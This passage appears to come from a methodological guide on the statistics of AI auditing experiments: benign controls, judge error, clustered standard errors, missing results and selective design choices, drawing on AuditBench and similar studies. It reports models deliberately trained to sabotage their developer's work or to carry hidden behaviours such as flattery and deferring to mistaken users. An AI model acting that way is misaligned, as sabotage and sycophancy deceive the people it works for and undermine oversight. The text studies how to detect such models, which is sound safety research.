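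Benign models serve as negative controls because there is nothing in them to find. They should go through the same kind of training as the planted models, since fine-tuning can make a model behave oddly whatever it is trained on. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it, and added two benign versions with related training. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours, a result that tossing a coin for each model would produce one time in 32.

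The automated agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The benign versions also misbehaved more than the publicly released Claude model, which hid the other two saboteurs in the averages. If the researchers had used the public model as their control, the agent would have appeared to succeed without human help, but it would have been detecting, at least in part, fine-tuning rather than sabotage.

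**Noise floors.** A tool's output can also match a planted behaviour by coincidence. To estimate how often, Szablewski and colleagues used each behaviour's judge to score the tool's output on models trained to have a different behaviour. For example, a judge that checks for words related to Italian food would score output from a model trained to mention submarines. The resulting score is the noise floor, and only higher scores count as evidence. The floor was very low for oracles, but many logit lens scores fell below it.

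*AuditBench* needs a similar control because an investigation counts as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses matches the planted behaviour. If each guess had a 5% chance of matching by luck, independently of the others, the agent would succeed in

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

of investigations without learning anything about the model. The true figure is probably lower, since the judge's instructions reject vague guesses, but it is likely to be higher for behaviours such as flattery, which an auditor might suspect in any chatbot. The agent also has no reason to report a clean model. Its instructions state that someone has planted a behaviour and encourage it to submit close to the full ten guesses if the evidence supports them.

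Comparing tools does not fully solve this problem, because a tool can change the kind of guesses the agent makes and so how often they are right by chance. The best remedy is to run the same agent on the original Llama and on a version fine-tuned on ordinary conversations, then check its guesses against all 14 behaviours. As a first step that needs no new investigations, researchers can ask the judge whether the existing guesses about each organism match any of the other 13 behaviours. They should exclude pairs of behaviours that overlap, such as flattery and encouraging emotional attachment.

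Published experiments differ in whether they include clean models. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tests a method for finding and removing backdoors in classifiers, and reports 12 false alarms on 48 clean models. The unnecessary repairs that followed lowered those models' accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

| Experiment | Models with nothing planted | Result on them |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues' game | None | Unknown |
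| *AuditBench* agent runs | None | Unknown |
| Taylor and colleagues | 3 of 5 | All 3 wrongly accused in the first round |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 2 of 5 | Neither accused |
| *LoRA as Oracle* | 48 | 12 wrongly flagged |
| TrojAI | About half of 19,264 | False alarms throughout the programme |

*Pando* has no clean models either, but they matter less there because its agents predict yes-or-no decisions, and a wrong guess lowers their score. An *AuditBench* agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

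### How common the fault is

Suppose a tool flags 90% of planted models and 5% of clean ones. The chance that a flagged model really has the fault, known as the positive predictive value, also depends on the share π of models that have it:

PPV = 0.90π / [0.90π + 0.05(1 − π)].

The table applies this to 1,000 models.

| | Half the models have the fault | One in 100 has it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged | 450 of 500 | 9 of 10 |
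| Clean models flagged | 25 of 500 | 49.5 of 990 |
| Flagged models that are faulty | 95% | 15% |

An experiment with equal numbers of planted and clean models therefore makes the tool's alarms look far more reliable than they would be if the fault were rare. If one model in 100 were faulty, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be correct. With the 25% false-alarm rate in *LoRA as Oracle*, only 4% of a method's alarms would be correct, even if it caught every faulty model.

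A tool with low predictive value can still be useful, because an alarm can be a reason to investigate further. A second alarm, from a test with the same error rates, would raise the 15% to 77% if the two tests' mistakes were independent. But two tools that both react to signs of fine-tuning will tend to raise the same false alarms, so the second will add much less.

Nobody knows how common hidden objectives are in real models. Researchers should therefore report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and calculate the predictive value for several plausible values of the prevalence, π. They can't calculate the predictive value if every test model has a planted objective, as in *AuditBench*, because measuring the false-alarm rate requires models without one.

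### When the judge is wrong

The experimenters know what they planted, but a language model usually decides whether an investigator's description matches it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains how the judge's mistakes distort a success rate. Let θ be the true rate, q₁ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (its sensitivity), and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects (its specificity). The judge will then report a rate of

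p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

With q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.95, a true rate of 20% becomes 22%, and a true rate of 40% becomes 39%. The difference between the two shrinks from 20 points to 17. If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can reverse the calculation:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / J, where J = q₀ + q₁ − 1.

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. When J is small, the correction divides by a number close to zero and magnifies any error in the estimates.

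A judge that treats two tools differently causes a more serious problem. Suppose both tools lead to correct guesses 30% of the time, but the second tool's wrong guesses are vaguer, and the judge accepts 20% of them, compared with 5% of the first tool's. The reported rates would be about 31% and 41%. Correcting both with the error rates measured on the first tool would give 30% and 42%, slightly widening the false difference.

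Fiedler found this kind of failure in real data, where language models judged two other models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. In one biology comparison, a correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. In simulations with a weak judge, the shared correction was worse than no correction when the judge's J differed enough between the two models.

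To measure the judge's error rates, people have to label some of the answers the judge has scored. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from this labelled sample, and notes that existing evaluations typically give none. For an auditing experiment, the sample should include right and wrong guesses from every tool, and the people labelling them should not know which tool produced each guess. Fiedler advises reporting J for each thing compared, as well as the difference between them with its confidence interval. The tools should share one set of error rates only if that interval includes zero, but a small sample can produce such an interval even when the judge's error rates differ between tools.

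The judge's instructions also affect whether it flags benign models. When Treutlein and colleagues asked a judge to look for any flaw that might indicate subtle sabotage, it found such flaws in the benign models. When they asked only for clear signs of sabotage, such as destructive actions that no mistake could explain, it still found them in all three saboteurs but not in the benign models.

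## Counting models and reporting uncertainty

Even with a perfect judge, an investigator agent that succeeds in 35.5% of runs this week might succeed in 34% or 38% next week, because its outputs and those of the model it questions are partly random. The success rate could also change if a second team repeated the experiment, because that team would plant different behaviours and train different models. Researchers need to report how much the success rate could vary for each reason, and the variation from using different behaviours and models is usually larger.

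### Standard errors for rates and means

For a proportion p from n independent repetitions, the Monte Carlo standard error is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For a mean, such as an average grade on a scale from 1 to 5, it is S/√n, where S is the standard deviation of the individual grades. Rearranging the first formula gives the number of repetitions needed for a chosen precision:

n = p(1 − p) / SE².

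Morris and colleagues apply this to a 95% confidence interval. To estimate its coverage with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, a statistician needs 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.005² = 1,900 repetitions. The worst case, p = 0.5, needs 10,000. Halving the standard error always takes four times as many repetitions.

The standard error should be well below the smallest difference that matters, such as a one-point change in coverage that would affect which method people use. Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) give this advice in *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*. The number of repetitions in their own registered plan turned out to be too small to guarantee the precision they wanted, so they raised it to 10,000 and disclosed the change.

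They also reviewed 321 articles from three psychology-methods journals and found 100 that contained a simulation study. Of these, 77 reported no uncertainty for their results, even though the reviewers counted a box plot as reporting it. Eight gave a reason for their number of repetitions, and three had calculated the number. Morris and colleagues had found similar results in medical statistics.

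The omission often does little harm in statistics. The median study in the review ran 900 repetitions per setting, so the standard error of a proportion was at most 1.7 percentage points. With 16 runs on a model organism, the standard error can be as high as 12.5 points.

### Repeated runs do not replicate the model

These formulas assume that the repetitions are independent. In a statistical simulation they usually are, because each one draws a new dataset. In *AuditBench*, each repetition was another investigation of the same model. If that model happens to reveal its hidden behavior easily, all 16 investigations are more likely to succeed.

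An auditing experiment has at least five levels at which chance or choice can change the result.

| Level | What a repetition would change | Number in *AuditBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What the researchers planted | 14 |
| Recipe | How they planted it and trained against disclosure | 4 per behaviour |
| Training seed | Random choices in training, such as the order of examples | 1 per recipe |
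| Agent run | The words the agent and the model happen to produce | 16 per model with each tool |
| Judge | The verdict on the same set of guesses | 1 per run |

If each level is nested inside the one above, the variance of the average success rate is

Var = σ²_B/B + σ²_R/(BR) + σ²_S/(BRS) + σ²_A/(BRSA) + σ²_J/(BRSAJ).

Each σ² is the variance that one level adds. B is the number of behaviours, R the number of recipes per behaviour, S the number of seeds per recipe, A the number of agent runs per model, and J the number of verdicts per run. In *AuditBench* the five denominators are 14, 56, 56, 896 and 896. Running the agent more often reduces only the last two terms.

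The formula simplifies the recipe and judge terms. *AuditBench* uses the same four recipes for every behaviour, so σ²_R should cover only how much a recipe's effect varies between behaviours, and researchers should report the average differences between recipes separately. The judge term covers only random inconsistency. If the judge is too lenient with every guess, repeating its verdicts will not correct the bias.

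With one seed per recipe, nobody can separate variation between seeds from variation between recipes. The variance between seeds, σ²_S, may be small. Szablewski and colleagues saw little effect from reordering the training data, but only in baking models that they could rarely read with their tools.

Ordinary language-model evaluations have a simpler version of this problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, discusses exams with several questions about each passage of text. A model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong, so the questions are not independent. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error,

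SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c [ Σᵢ (s_ic − s̄) ]² ),

where s_ic is the score on question i in cluster c and s̄ is the overall average. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them, so errors that occur together count together. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On another reading exam it rose by only 10%, so the correction is not always large.

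Many evaluations leave out some sources of uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis in which Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### The AuditBench calculation

With ordinary chat access, the *AuditBench* agent investigated 56 models 16 times each, for a total of 896 runs, and succeeded in 35.5% of them. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of

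√( 0.355 × 0.645 / 896 ) = 1.6 percentage points.

Each behaviour accounts for 64 of the runs. Suppose that any two runs on the same behaviour have a correlation of 0.4. This value is an assumption, chosen for illustration. The design effect, which is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, is then

1 + (64 − 1) × 0.4 = 26.2.

The standard error becomes 1.6 × √26.2 = 8.2 points, and the 896 runs give about as much information as 896 / 26.2 = 34 independent ones. More runs would barely help, because with 14 behaviours and this correlation, the effective sample size can never exceed 14 / 0.4 = 35.

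The counts in Sheshadri and colleagues' text suggest that an assumed correlation of 0.4 is not too high. The agent found the hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 17 of 64. It also reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond. If "reliably" means 60 of 64 runs for each, the agent must have found the other nine behaviours in about 11% of runs on average. The correlation would then be at least 0.6 and the standard error about 10 points. Anyone with the results of the individual runs can calculate the correlation instead of assuming it.

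The figure of 8.2 points applies if the claim is about a larger class of behaviours that researchers might have planted, with the 14 in *AuditBench* representing that class. Miller likewise treats exam questions as random draws from a much larger unseen set. Nobody drew the *AuditBench* behaviours at random, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much the rate might change with another list. If the claim is only about these 56 models, differences between behaviours are not a source of error, and the standard error is at most about 1.2 points. The naive figure of 1.6 points is wrong for both claims.

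With only 14 clusters, the clustered standard error is uncertain, so a common precaution is to build the 95% interval with a multiplier of 2.16, from the t-distribution with 13 degrees of freedom, instead of 1.96. This gives an interval of 18% to 53%, compared with 32% to 39% for the naive one.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library, estimates uncertainty by resampling whole clusters instead of single observations. For *AuditBench*, this would mean repeatedly drawing 14 behaviours with replacement, keeping all the runs on each, and recalculating the success rate. A mixed-effects model instead estimates the variance at each level and can handle many tools at once. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that this approach generalises Miller's formulas, but notes that it pools the clusters into one estimate of variance. The two methods can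 disagree if some clusters are much more uniform than others, so it is worth running both.

### Very small samples

In the auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found the hidden objective. The usual formula gives a standard error of 22 points and a 95% interval from 33% to 117%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. For samples this small, researchers should use an exact interval, which here runs from 19% to 99%. Its lower end is the success rate at which three or more of four teams would succeed only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would succeed only 2.5% of the time.

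The same calculation is sobering for several other results in this literature.

| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three of four teams found the objective | 75% | 19–99% |
| A human auditor classified all five of Treutlein and colleagues' models correctly | 100% | 48–100% |
| That auditor accused neither of the two benign models | 0% | 0–84% |
| *LoRA as Oracle* flagged 12 of 48 clean models | 25% | 14–40% |
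| An activation oracle helped the agent in 14 of 16 runs on one *AuditBench* model | 88% | 62–98% |

Two benign models give almost no information about a false-alarm rate, however well the auditor did, while the 48 clean models give a usable estimate. The last row shows that 16 runs on a given model are enough to distinguish a good tool from a useless one, but not to distinguish two good tools. On that model the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder, and equally good tools would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about one time in 20.

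These intervals also account for only one level of variation. All four teams in the auditing game examined the same model, so the interval of 19% to 99% describes how other teams might do on that model and gives no information about other models.

### Comparing tools on the same models

Most auditing experiments compare tools, and here the design can remove much of the uncertainty. If every tool runs on the same models, a researcher can calculate the difference D_b between two tools for each behaviour b, and then the standard error of the average difference:

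SE = √( Σ_b (D_b − D̄)² / [B(B − 1)] ).

Any difficulty that the tools share cancels out. In terms of the separate standard errors of tools 1 and 2,

SE² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 · SE₁ · SE₂ · corr,

where corr is the correlation between the two tools' results across behaviours. If the tools have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance at no cost. Miller recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation whenever two models take the same exam, and the advice carries over to two tools on the same models.

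Pairing helps little if the tools succeed on different behaviours. Petri's reports, for example, lowered the *AuditBench* agent's success rate by 4.6 points. If the runs were independent, the standard error of this drop would be 2.2 points, and the drop would look statistically significant. But with Petri, success fell by 36 points on animal welfare and rose by 37.5 on deferring to users. Even if the other 12 behaviours all changed by the same amount as each other, the paired standard error across behaviours would be 3.9 points, so Petri's reports could easily have raised the success rate on a different list of behaviours.

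The evidence for the best tool's advantage is much stronger. Text completion with a helper model raised success by 22.5 points. The interval around this gain would include zero only if the standard deviation of the gain across behaviours reached about 39 points. That is unlikely, because the gains came mostly from the document-trained half of the models, so few behaviours can have gained much more than 50 points on average.

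Testing many tools also raises the risk of a false positive. If 12 useless tools each have a 5% chance of appearing to beat chat alone, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is 46%. *evalci* corrects for this across every pairwise comparison, including those the researcher might have preferred to leave out.

### Missing results

Sometimes a tool gives no usable result. An agent may run out of time, a steered model may produce gibberish, or a search may return nothing. Discarding a model organism removes it from every tool's results, but when only one tool fails, the comparison can become unfair, especially if that tool fails on the hardest cases.

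Suppose a team tests a tool on 50 models. The tool's output is incoherent on the 10 hardest. On the other 40, an agent succeeds 24 times with the tool and 24 times with chat alone. With chat alone, the agent also succeeds on one of the 10 hardest.

| How the team treats the 10 failures | With the tool | Chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Drops them for the tool only | 24 of 40 (60%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Drops them for both | 24 of 40 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
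| Counts them as misses | 24 of 50 (48%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Lets the agent fall back on chat | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

The practice in the first row makes a useless tool look good, and it is also the most common one in statistics. Pawel and colleagues could tell how 81 simulation studies had dealt with failures. Of these, 35 dropped only the failing method's results and nine dropped the repetition for every method. Sixty-five gave no clear reason for their choice.

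The right way to count these failures depends on the question. Counting them as misses suits a claim about the tool by itself, because an auditor whose tool returns nothing has not found the hidden behaviour. If a real auditor would fall back on chat, the last row describes the actual procedure. Dropping the affected models for both methods limits the claim to models on which the tool works.

The cause of the failure also matters. If a run hit a time or memory limit, a true result exists and more computing would reveal it. But if the output was meaningless, there is no true result, and any estimate based on the tool's other scores would be made up.

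A model organism found to be incoherent after the experiment is harder to classify. It is safest to retrain it and repeat every experiment, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with their KTO models. A team that can't do this can calculate the success rate twice, counting the affected runs first as successes and then as failures. If three of 56 models are affected, the two rates differ by about five percentage points, and readers can see whether the conclusion holds in both cases.

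Morris and colleagues treat the number of missing results as the first performance measure to examine. Only 19 of the 100 studies that Siepe and colleagues reviewed reported how often their methods produced a result.

### Variance in discovered circuits

Interpretability results also vary with the sample, although researchers usually present a circuit as a single finding. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats circuit discovery as an estimation problem. A discovery method averages, over many inputs, how much intervening on each connection changes the model's output, and keeps the connections with the largest averages. The circuit is therefore an estimate, and another sample of inputs may produce a different circuit.

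A connection's effect varies a lot across inputs. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often about half the mean, and with edge attribution patching it often exceeded the mean.

To see what this does to circuits, the team resampled the inputs 100 times, ran the whole discovery procedure on each sample, and compared the results with the Jaccard index,

J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit).

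Two circuits are scored by dividing the number of connections they share by the number of distinct connections across both, so two ten-connection circuits that share seven score 7/13 = 0.54. Averaged over three models and three tasks, circuits from resampled inputs scored 0.56, and circuits from newly generated datasets scored 0.79. A second team would be more likely to use a new dataset than a resampled one, so the higher figure may better predict how closely two teams' circuits would match.

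The choice of settings could matter more than the sample. On one task in a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, changing how the method combined effects and how it intervened produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical circuit was only 0.09. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so neither was clearly better. On the Mary-and-John task, all the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. Their instability is less worrying, because circuits that inaccurate should not be accepted anyway.

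Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They stress that this threshold is tentative. Their index counts every connection equally, so a circuit can score badly even when only its peripheral connections change. They also tested only one family of fast discovery methods.

A method can be stable but inaccurate if it returns the same wrong circuit every time. Planted circuits let researchers measure both stability and accuracy by reporting the spread of precision and recall across resamples. Resampling inputs doesn't show whether the method works on other networks with the same circuit, so researchers have to train more networks to test that.

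### Checking results as they arrive

Researchers often watch an experiment while it runs and stop when the answer looks clear. This makes an ordinary 95% interval unreliable, because its one-in-20 chance of missing the true value applies only to a single sample size fixed in advance. Checking after every batch raises the chance that at least one of the intervals will miss.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts confidence sequences to interpretability experiments. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every observation, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain the true value. The simplest version divides the permitted error δ = 0.05 among the looks. For scores between 0 and 1, the interval after n observations is the average plus or minus

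√( log(2/δₙ) / (2n) ), with δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²).

The δₙ add up to δ, so the chance that any interval misses the true value is at most 5%. After 2,000 observations the half-width is 7.0 points, compared with 3.0 for the equivalent interval with a fixed sample size.

A second version is much narrower when scores vary little. It imagines a gambler who bets against each possible value m of the true average, with winnings after n observations of

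Kₙ(m) = Π (1 + λₜ(Yₜ − m)).

Here Yₜ is the score at step t and λₜ is a bet chosen using only earlier results. If m is the true average, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The method therefore rules out any m against which the gambler has multiplied the stake by 20.

Asiaee tested both versions on circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Each test restored one circuit's activations in a corrupted prompt and measured how much of the model's normal preference for the right name came back. For the 13-head circuit, the betting method needed 102 observations to show that average recovery was at least 90%, while the simple version needed 1,875. The difference was so large because nearly all the scores were close to 1. Auditing results with a success rate near 35% vary far more from run to run, so the difference there would be much smaller.

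The certificate covers only the chosen measure and interventions. In a small image classifier, several simplified versions of the network matched the original at least 90% of the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but none did when the chance was 50%. Asiaee also notes that a narrow interval does not show that the measure captures the real mechanism.

Auditing experiments that stop early also have to distinguish between runs, behaviours and models. Results from an experiment stopped after 200 runs on one model can support a claim about that model. To support a claim about a class of models, each observation in the sequence has to be a new model, or a new behaviour with all its runs averaged.

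### Splitting a fixed budget

Researchers can remove some noise without more runs. If a planted behaviour shows up in a single token, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question, they can read the model's probability for that token instead of sampling answers. Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often. This can change the quantity being measured. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. Its average score is 67%, but at temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer and scores 75%.

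The remaining choice is between more behaviours and more runs on each. Let c be the cost of adding a behaviour, including its data, training and checks, measured in agent runs. Let ρ be the correlation between runs on the same behaviour. The number of runs per behaviour that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget is

k = √( c(1 − ρ) / ρ ).

Suppose a new behaviour takes the same resources as 100 runs, and ρ is again 0.4. Then k = √150, or about 12. The table compares ways to use the resources needed for 14 behaviours with 64 runs each.

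| Runs per behaviour | Behaviours the budget allows | Standard error at 35.5% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 10.2 points |
| 4 | 22 | 7.6 points |
| 12 | 20 | 7.2 points |
| 64 | 14 | 8.2 points |
| 474 | 4 | 15.2 points |

Anything from 4 to 64 runs per behaviour gives a similar result, but putting most of the budget into a few behaviours is a serious mistake. Even with unlimited runs on each, the team would need at least 37 behaviours to bring the standard error down to 5 points. Siepe and colleagues describe the same trade-off in simulation studies, where unnecessary repetitions use up computing time that could go to more settings.

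A paired comparison calls for more runs per model, because much of the variation between behaviours cancels, which lowers the relevant ρ and raises the best k. If two tools' differences had a ρ of 0.1, the best k would be 30. A team that wants to describe individual models also needs many runs on each, because 16 runs leave a standard error of up to 12.5 points per model. If the models already exist and are free to reuse, a team should run every tool on all of them before repeating any run.

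## Limiting selective design choices

When researchers try several versions of an experiment and report the one they like best, they introduce an error that the standard error doesn't cover. The standard error describes only how much a result would vary if a team repeated the same experiment. Running each version more often doesn't reduce the error from selection, and readers usually can't see it.

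### An invented method

Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, demonstrated the problem by inventing a useless method and making it look good. The method, called AINET, predicts yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a patient will develop a disease. It modifies the elastic net, a standard form of regression that penalises large coefficients so that the model does not fit noise. AINET multiplies the penalty on each variable j by a weight,

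wⱼ = 1 − (importance of j) / (total importance of all variables),

where the importance comes from a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. Penalising important variables less sounds sensible. But with 20 variables the weights average 0.95, so AINET is usually almost the same as the elastic net.

The team preregistered a simulation study by archiving a dated copy of the design before running it. The 128 conditions varied in sample size, number of variables, correlation between the variables and how common the outcome was. In each condition, the team simulated 2,000 datasets and tested the predictions on 10,000 new cases per dataset. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). They chose 2,000 datasets per condition to bring the score's standard error down to 0.0001.

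As expected, AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net. Logistic regression beat AINET in most conditions. The team then took three steps to make AINET look better, and noted how a researcher could excuse some of them.

1. They changed the data-generating process, so that only a few variables affected the outcome and one effect was non-linear. AINET now beat logistic regression when there were few events (cases with the outcome) per variable.
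2. They removed the elastic net from the comparison, because it still did about as well as AINET. A researcher could argue that the three remaining competitors already included one less flexible method, one more flexible method and one about as flexible as AINET.
3. They reported only the conditions with few events per variable. The excuse could be that journals want short papers, or that AINET is meant for data with many variables.

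AINET now appeared to improve on well-established methods. Pawel, Kook and Reeve had not falsified any of the remaining results, and more repetitions would only have made the estimates of the same differences in AINET's favor more precise. The demonstration doesn't show how often selective design choices have this effect in practice. The team made those choices deliberately, but they believe that researchers who do the same thing rarely mean to mislead.

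### Questionable practices by stage

Pawel, Kook and Reeve list 20 questionable practices. Seven are failures at the design stage to specify the aim, the data-generating process, the methods and their settings, the estimands, the evaluation criteria or the treatment of missing results, or to justify the number of repetitions. Eight occur during execution, when researchers use the freedom a vague design leaves them. The table gives a counterpart for each of these in work on planted models.

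| What researchers change to get the result they want | Counterpart with planted models |
|---|---|
| The aim of the study | Switching from "the agent names the behaviour" to "the tool's output contains evidence of it" |
| The data-generating process | Trying other behaviours, training recipes or base models |
| The competing methods | Dropping a strong black-box tool |
| The tuning of some methods | Choosing the best layer or steering strength for one tool and leaving the others at their defaults |
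| The evaluation criteria | Changing the prompt set, the judge, or the grade that counts as success |
| The rules for missing results | Excluding failed runs or damaged organisms after seeing the scores |
| The number of repetitions | Adding runs until the difference looks significant |
| The random seed | Retraining an organism until the tool works on it |

The remaining five practices concern reporting. Researchers may present a choice as planned when they made it after seeing the results, report only favourable results, leave out the Monte Carlo uncertainty, withhold the code, or describe the study too vaguely for anyone to repeat it.

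Many of the practices in the table are also normal ways to learn how a method works. Trying another layer is reasonable and misleads readers only if the report omits the layers that did worse. Choosing a favourable seed is much harder to defend. Seeds matter little in a simulation with thousands of repetitions, but an auditing study often trains one model per recipe, so a lucky training run could affect every score for that model.

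### How far a ranking can move

Even a comparison meant to be fair can be designed and analysed in several ways. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a benchmark of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival on 18 real datasets. Some of them had worked on the original benchmark, which was designed to be neutral. They considered nine selections of datasets, two performance measures, four ways to fill in missing results and four ways to average across datasets. These options combine into 288 defensible analyses (9 × 2 × 4 × 4).

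Of the 13 methods, eight came first in at least one analysis, and four others came second in at least one. The remaining one, a reference method that ignores all information about the individual patient, still ranked as high as third. Ten methods also came last or tied for last in some analysis.

Nobody would run all 288 analyses to promote a method, so the team also simulated a more natural process. They started from the original analysis and changed one choice at a time, keeping whichever option gave a chosen method its best rank. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and three more came within one place of it. Eleven of the 13 needed no more than two changes.

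The choice of datasets and performance measure affected the rankings most, and using fewer datasets made them less stable. Many of the methods performed similarly, so small changes in score could move a method several places. Reporting the size of the differences as well as the ranks would have made this similarity obvious. Rankings would be more stable in a benchmark with one clearly superior method.

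An auditing study with three base models, four recipes, three layers, two prompt sets, two judges and two success thresholds also easily reaches 288 combinations, not counting the choice of behaviour. The choice of test cases matters here too, as the differences between the four *AuditBench* training combinations show.

### The best of several scores

Choosing the highest of several scores produces an apparent improvement even when all the options are equally good. Suppose k scores have the same true value μ and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The highest score is on average

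μ + c(k)·σ, where c(k) = ∫ z · k · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(k−1) dz.

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The function c(k) is 0.85 for the best of 3 scores and 1.67 for the best of 13.

For example, suppose a tool reveals a behaviour in half of all runs whichever layer it reads. With 16 runs per layer, the standard deviation of the measured rate is 12.5 percentage points, so the best of three layers would score about 61% on average. The best of 13 versions of the tool's instructions would score about 71%. An equally effective baseline that the team tried in only one configuration would average 50%, so the tool would seem to beat it.

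The gain from picking the best score is smaller if the scores share some of their noise, as scores from neighbouring layers probably do when the tool reads those layers on the same texts. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Selection also matters less when real differences are large. In *AuditBench*, the standard error from rerunning the agent on the same 56 models was at most about 1.2 points. Picking the best of 13 equally good configurations would add about 2 points, far too little to explain the 22.5-point lead of text completion with a helper model.

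Several experiments on planted models involved selective design choices, which the researchers disclosed in different ways. Szablewski and colleagues state that they took the maximum score over layers. Because they did this for every model, it inflates the scores more than the comparisons between recipes. Sheshadri and colleagues disclose which models they used for tuning, and Zhong and colleagues report how many ideas their coding agent tried. The Anthropic researchers warn that they developed their auditing agent on the same game they used to test it.

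All four disclosures are useful, but a reader can correct for a choice only if the report also gives the results of the alternatives. If the choice was a layer, the report should give the score at every layer. A better solution is to choose the layer on development models and report its score on separate test models. The two sets of models should have different behaviours, because a tool tuned on one version of a behaviour has an advantage on every other version of it.

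Holding out behaviours makes the estimate less precise. If a team with 14 behaviours uses four for development, the standard error across the remaining ten is about 18% larger than across all 14, since √(14/10) ≈ 1.18.

### Why new methods do best in their own papers

If researchers tend to choose test cases that suit their method, the method should do worse on test cases chosen by others. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (Nießl, Hoffmann et al., 2022) tested this by taking two papers that proposed methods for the same task and running each method on the other paper's design. It did this for two tasks, grouping cancer patients into subtypes and finding genes whose activity differs between conditions.

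| Method | In its own paper's design | In the other paper's design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus (subtypes) | Clearly best of 4 methods | Among the 3 worst at finding groups with different survival |
| NEMO (subtypes) | Best overall, by a small margin | Still best |
| SFMEB (genes) | Best in 13 of 15 settings | Worse than every competitor in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg (genes) | Generally good, but failed in some settings | Worse than every competitor in 10 of 15 settings |

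Three of the four methods did worse, mainly because the data changed. The result for PINSPlus is especially striking because both papers used cancer data from the same public source, and the datasets differed mostly in how the authors had prepared them. All ten cancer types in the second paper had also been in the first, where PINSPlus found significant survival differences for nine of them.

Selective choice is only one possible explanation. Developers may also overfit a method to their own test cases by adjusting it repeatedly during testing. They know their own method better than they know its competitors, and they may have designed it for a particular kind of data, on which it really is better. Nießl and colleagues found no sign that the original authors had rigged anything. NEMO, the method that held up, was also the one whose authors had reused the design of an earlier comparison study.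 This fits the idea that fixing the design in advance helps, but four methods are too few to establish it.

The experiment was possible only because the four papers had published working code, which most of the candidate papers had not. The code also exposed an error in the SFMEB paper, where a software default had reversed some of the accuracy scores. The error had favored the competing methods, and correcting it made SFMEB look better on its own design.

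Alignment researchers could run the same kind of experiment with little extra work, because they often release their organisms. For instance, one team could test Minder and colleagues' activation-difference method on *AuditBench*, and the *AuditBench* tools on Minder and colleagues' organisms. If both the method and the tools performed much worse after the swap, that would suggest that each set of test cases suits the tools developed with it.

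### Exploratory and confirmatory studies

Selective choices do most harm when researchers present a search for something that works as a test of whether it works. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, distinguish these as exploratory and confirmatory research. Exploratory research looks for patterns and may not start from a precise hypothesis. It should be sensitive enough not to miss a promising idea. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis stated beforehand, with a design chosen for that purpose, and should rarely produce false positives.

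Their survey of two biostatistics journals found 115 articles from 2023 that evaluated methods on real or simulated data. None described any part of its research as exploratory or confirmatory, and only one stated explicit hypotheses. In 106 of the articles, the authors evaluated at least one new method of their own. Many authors wrote that results were "as expected", so they presumably had hypotheses they never stated.

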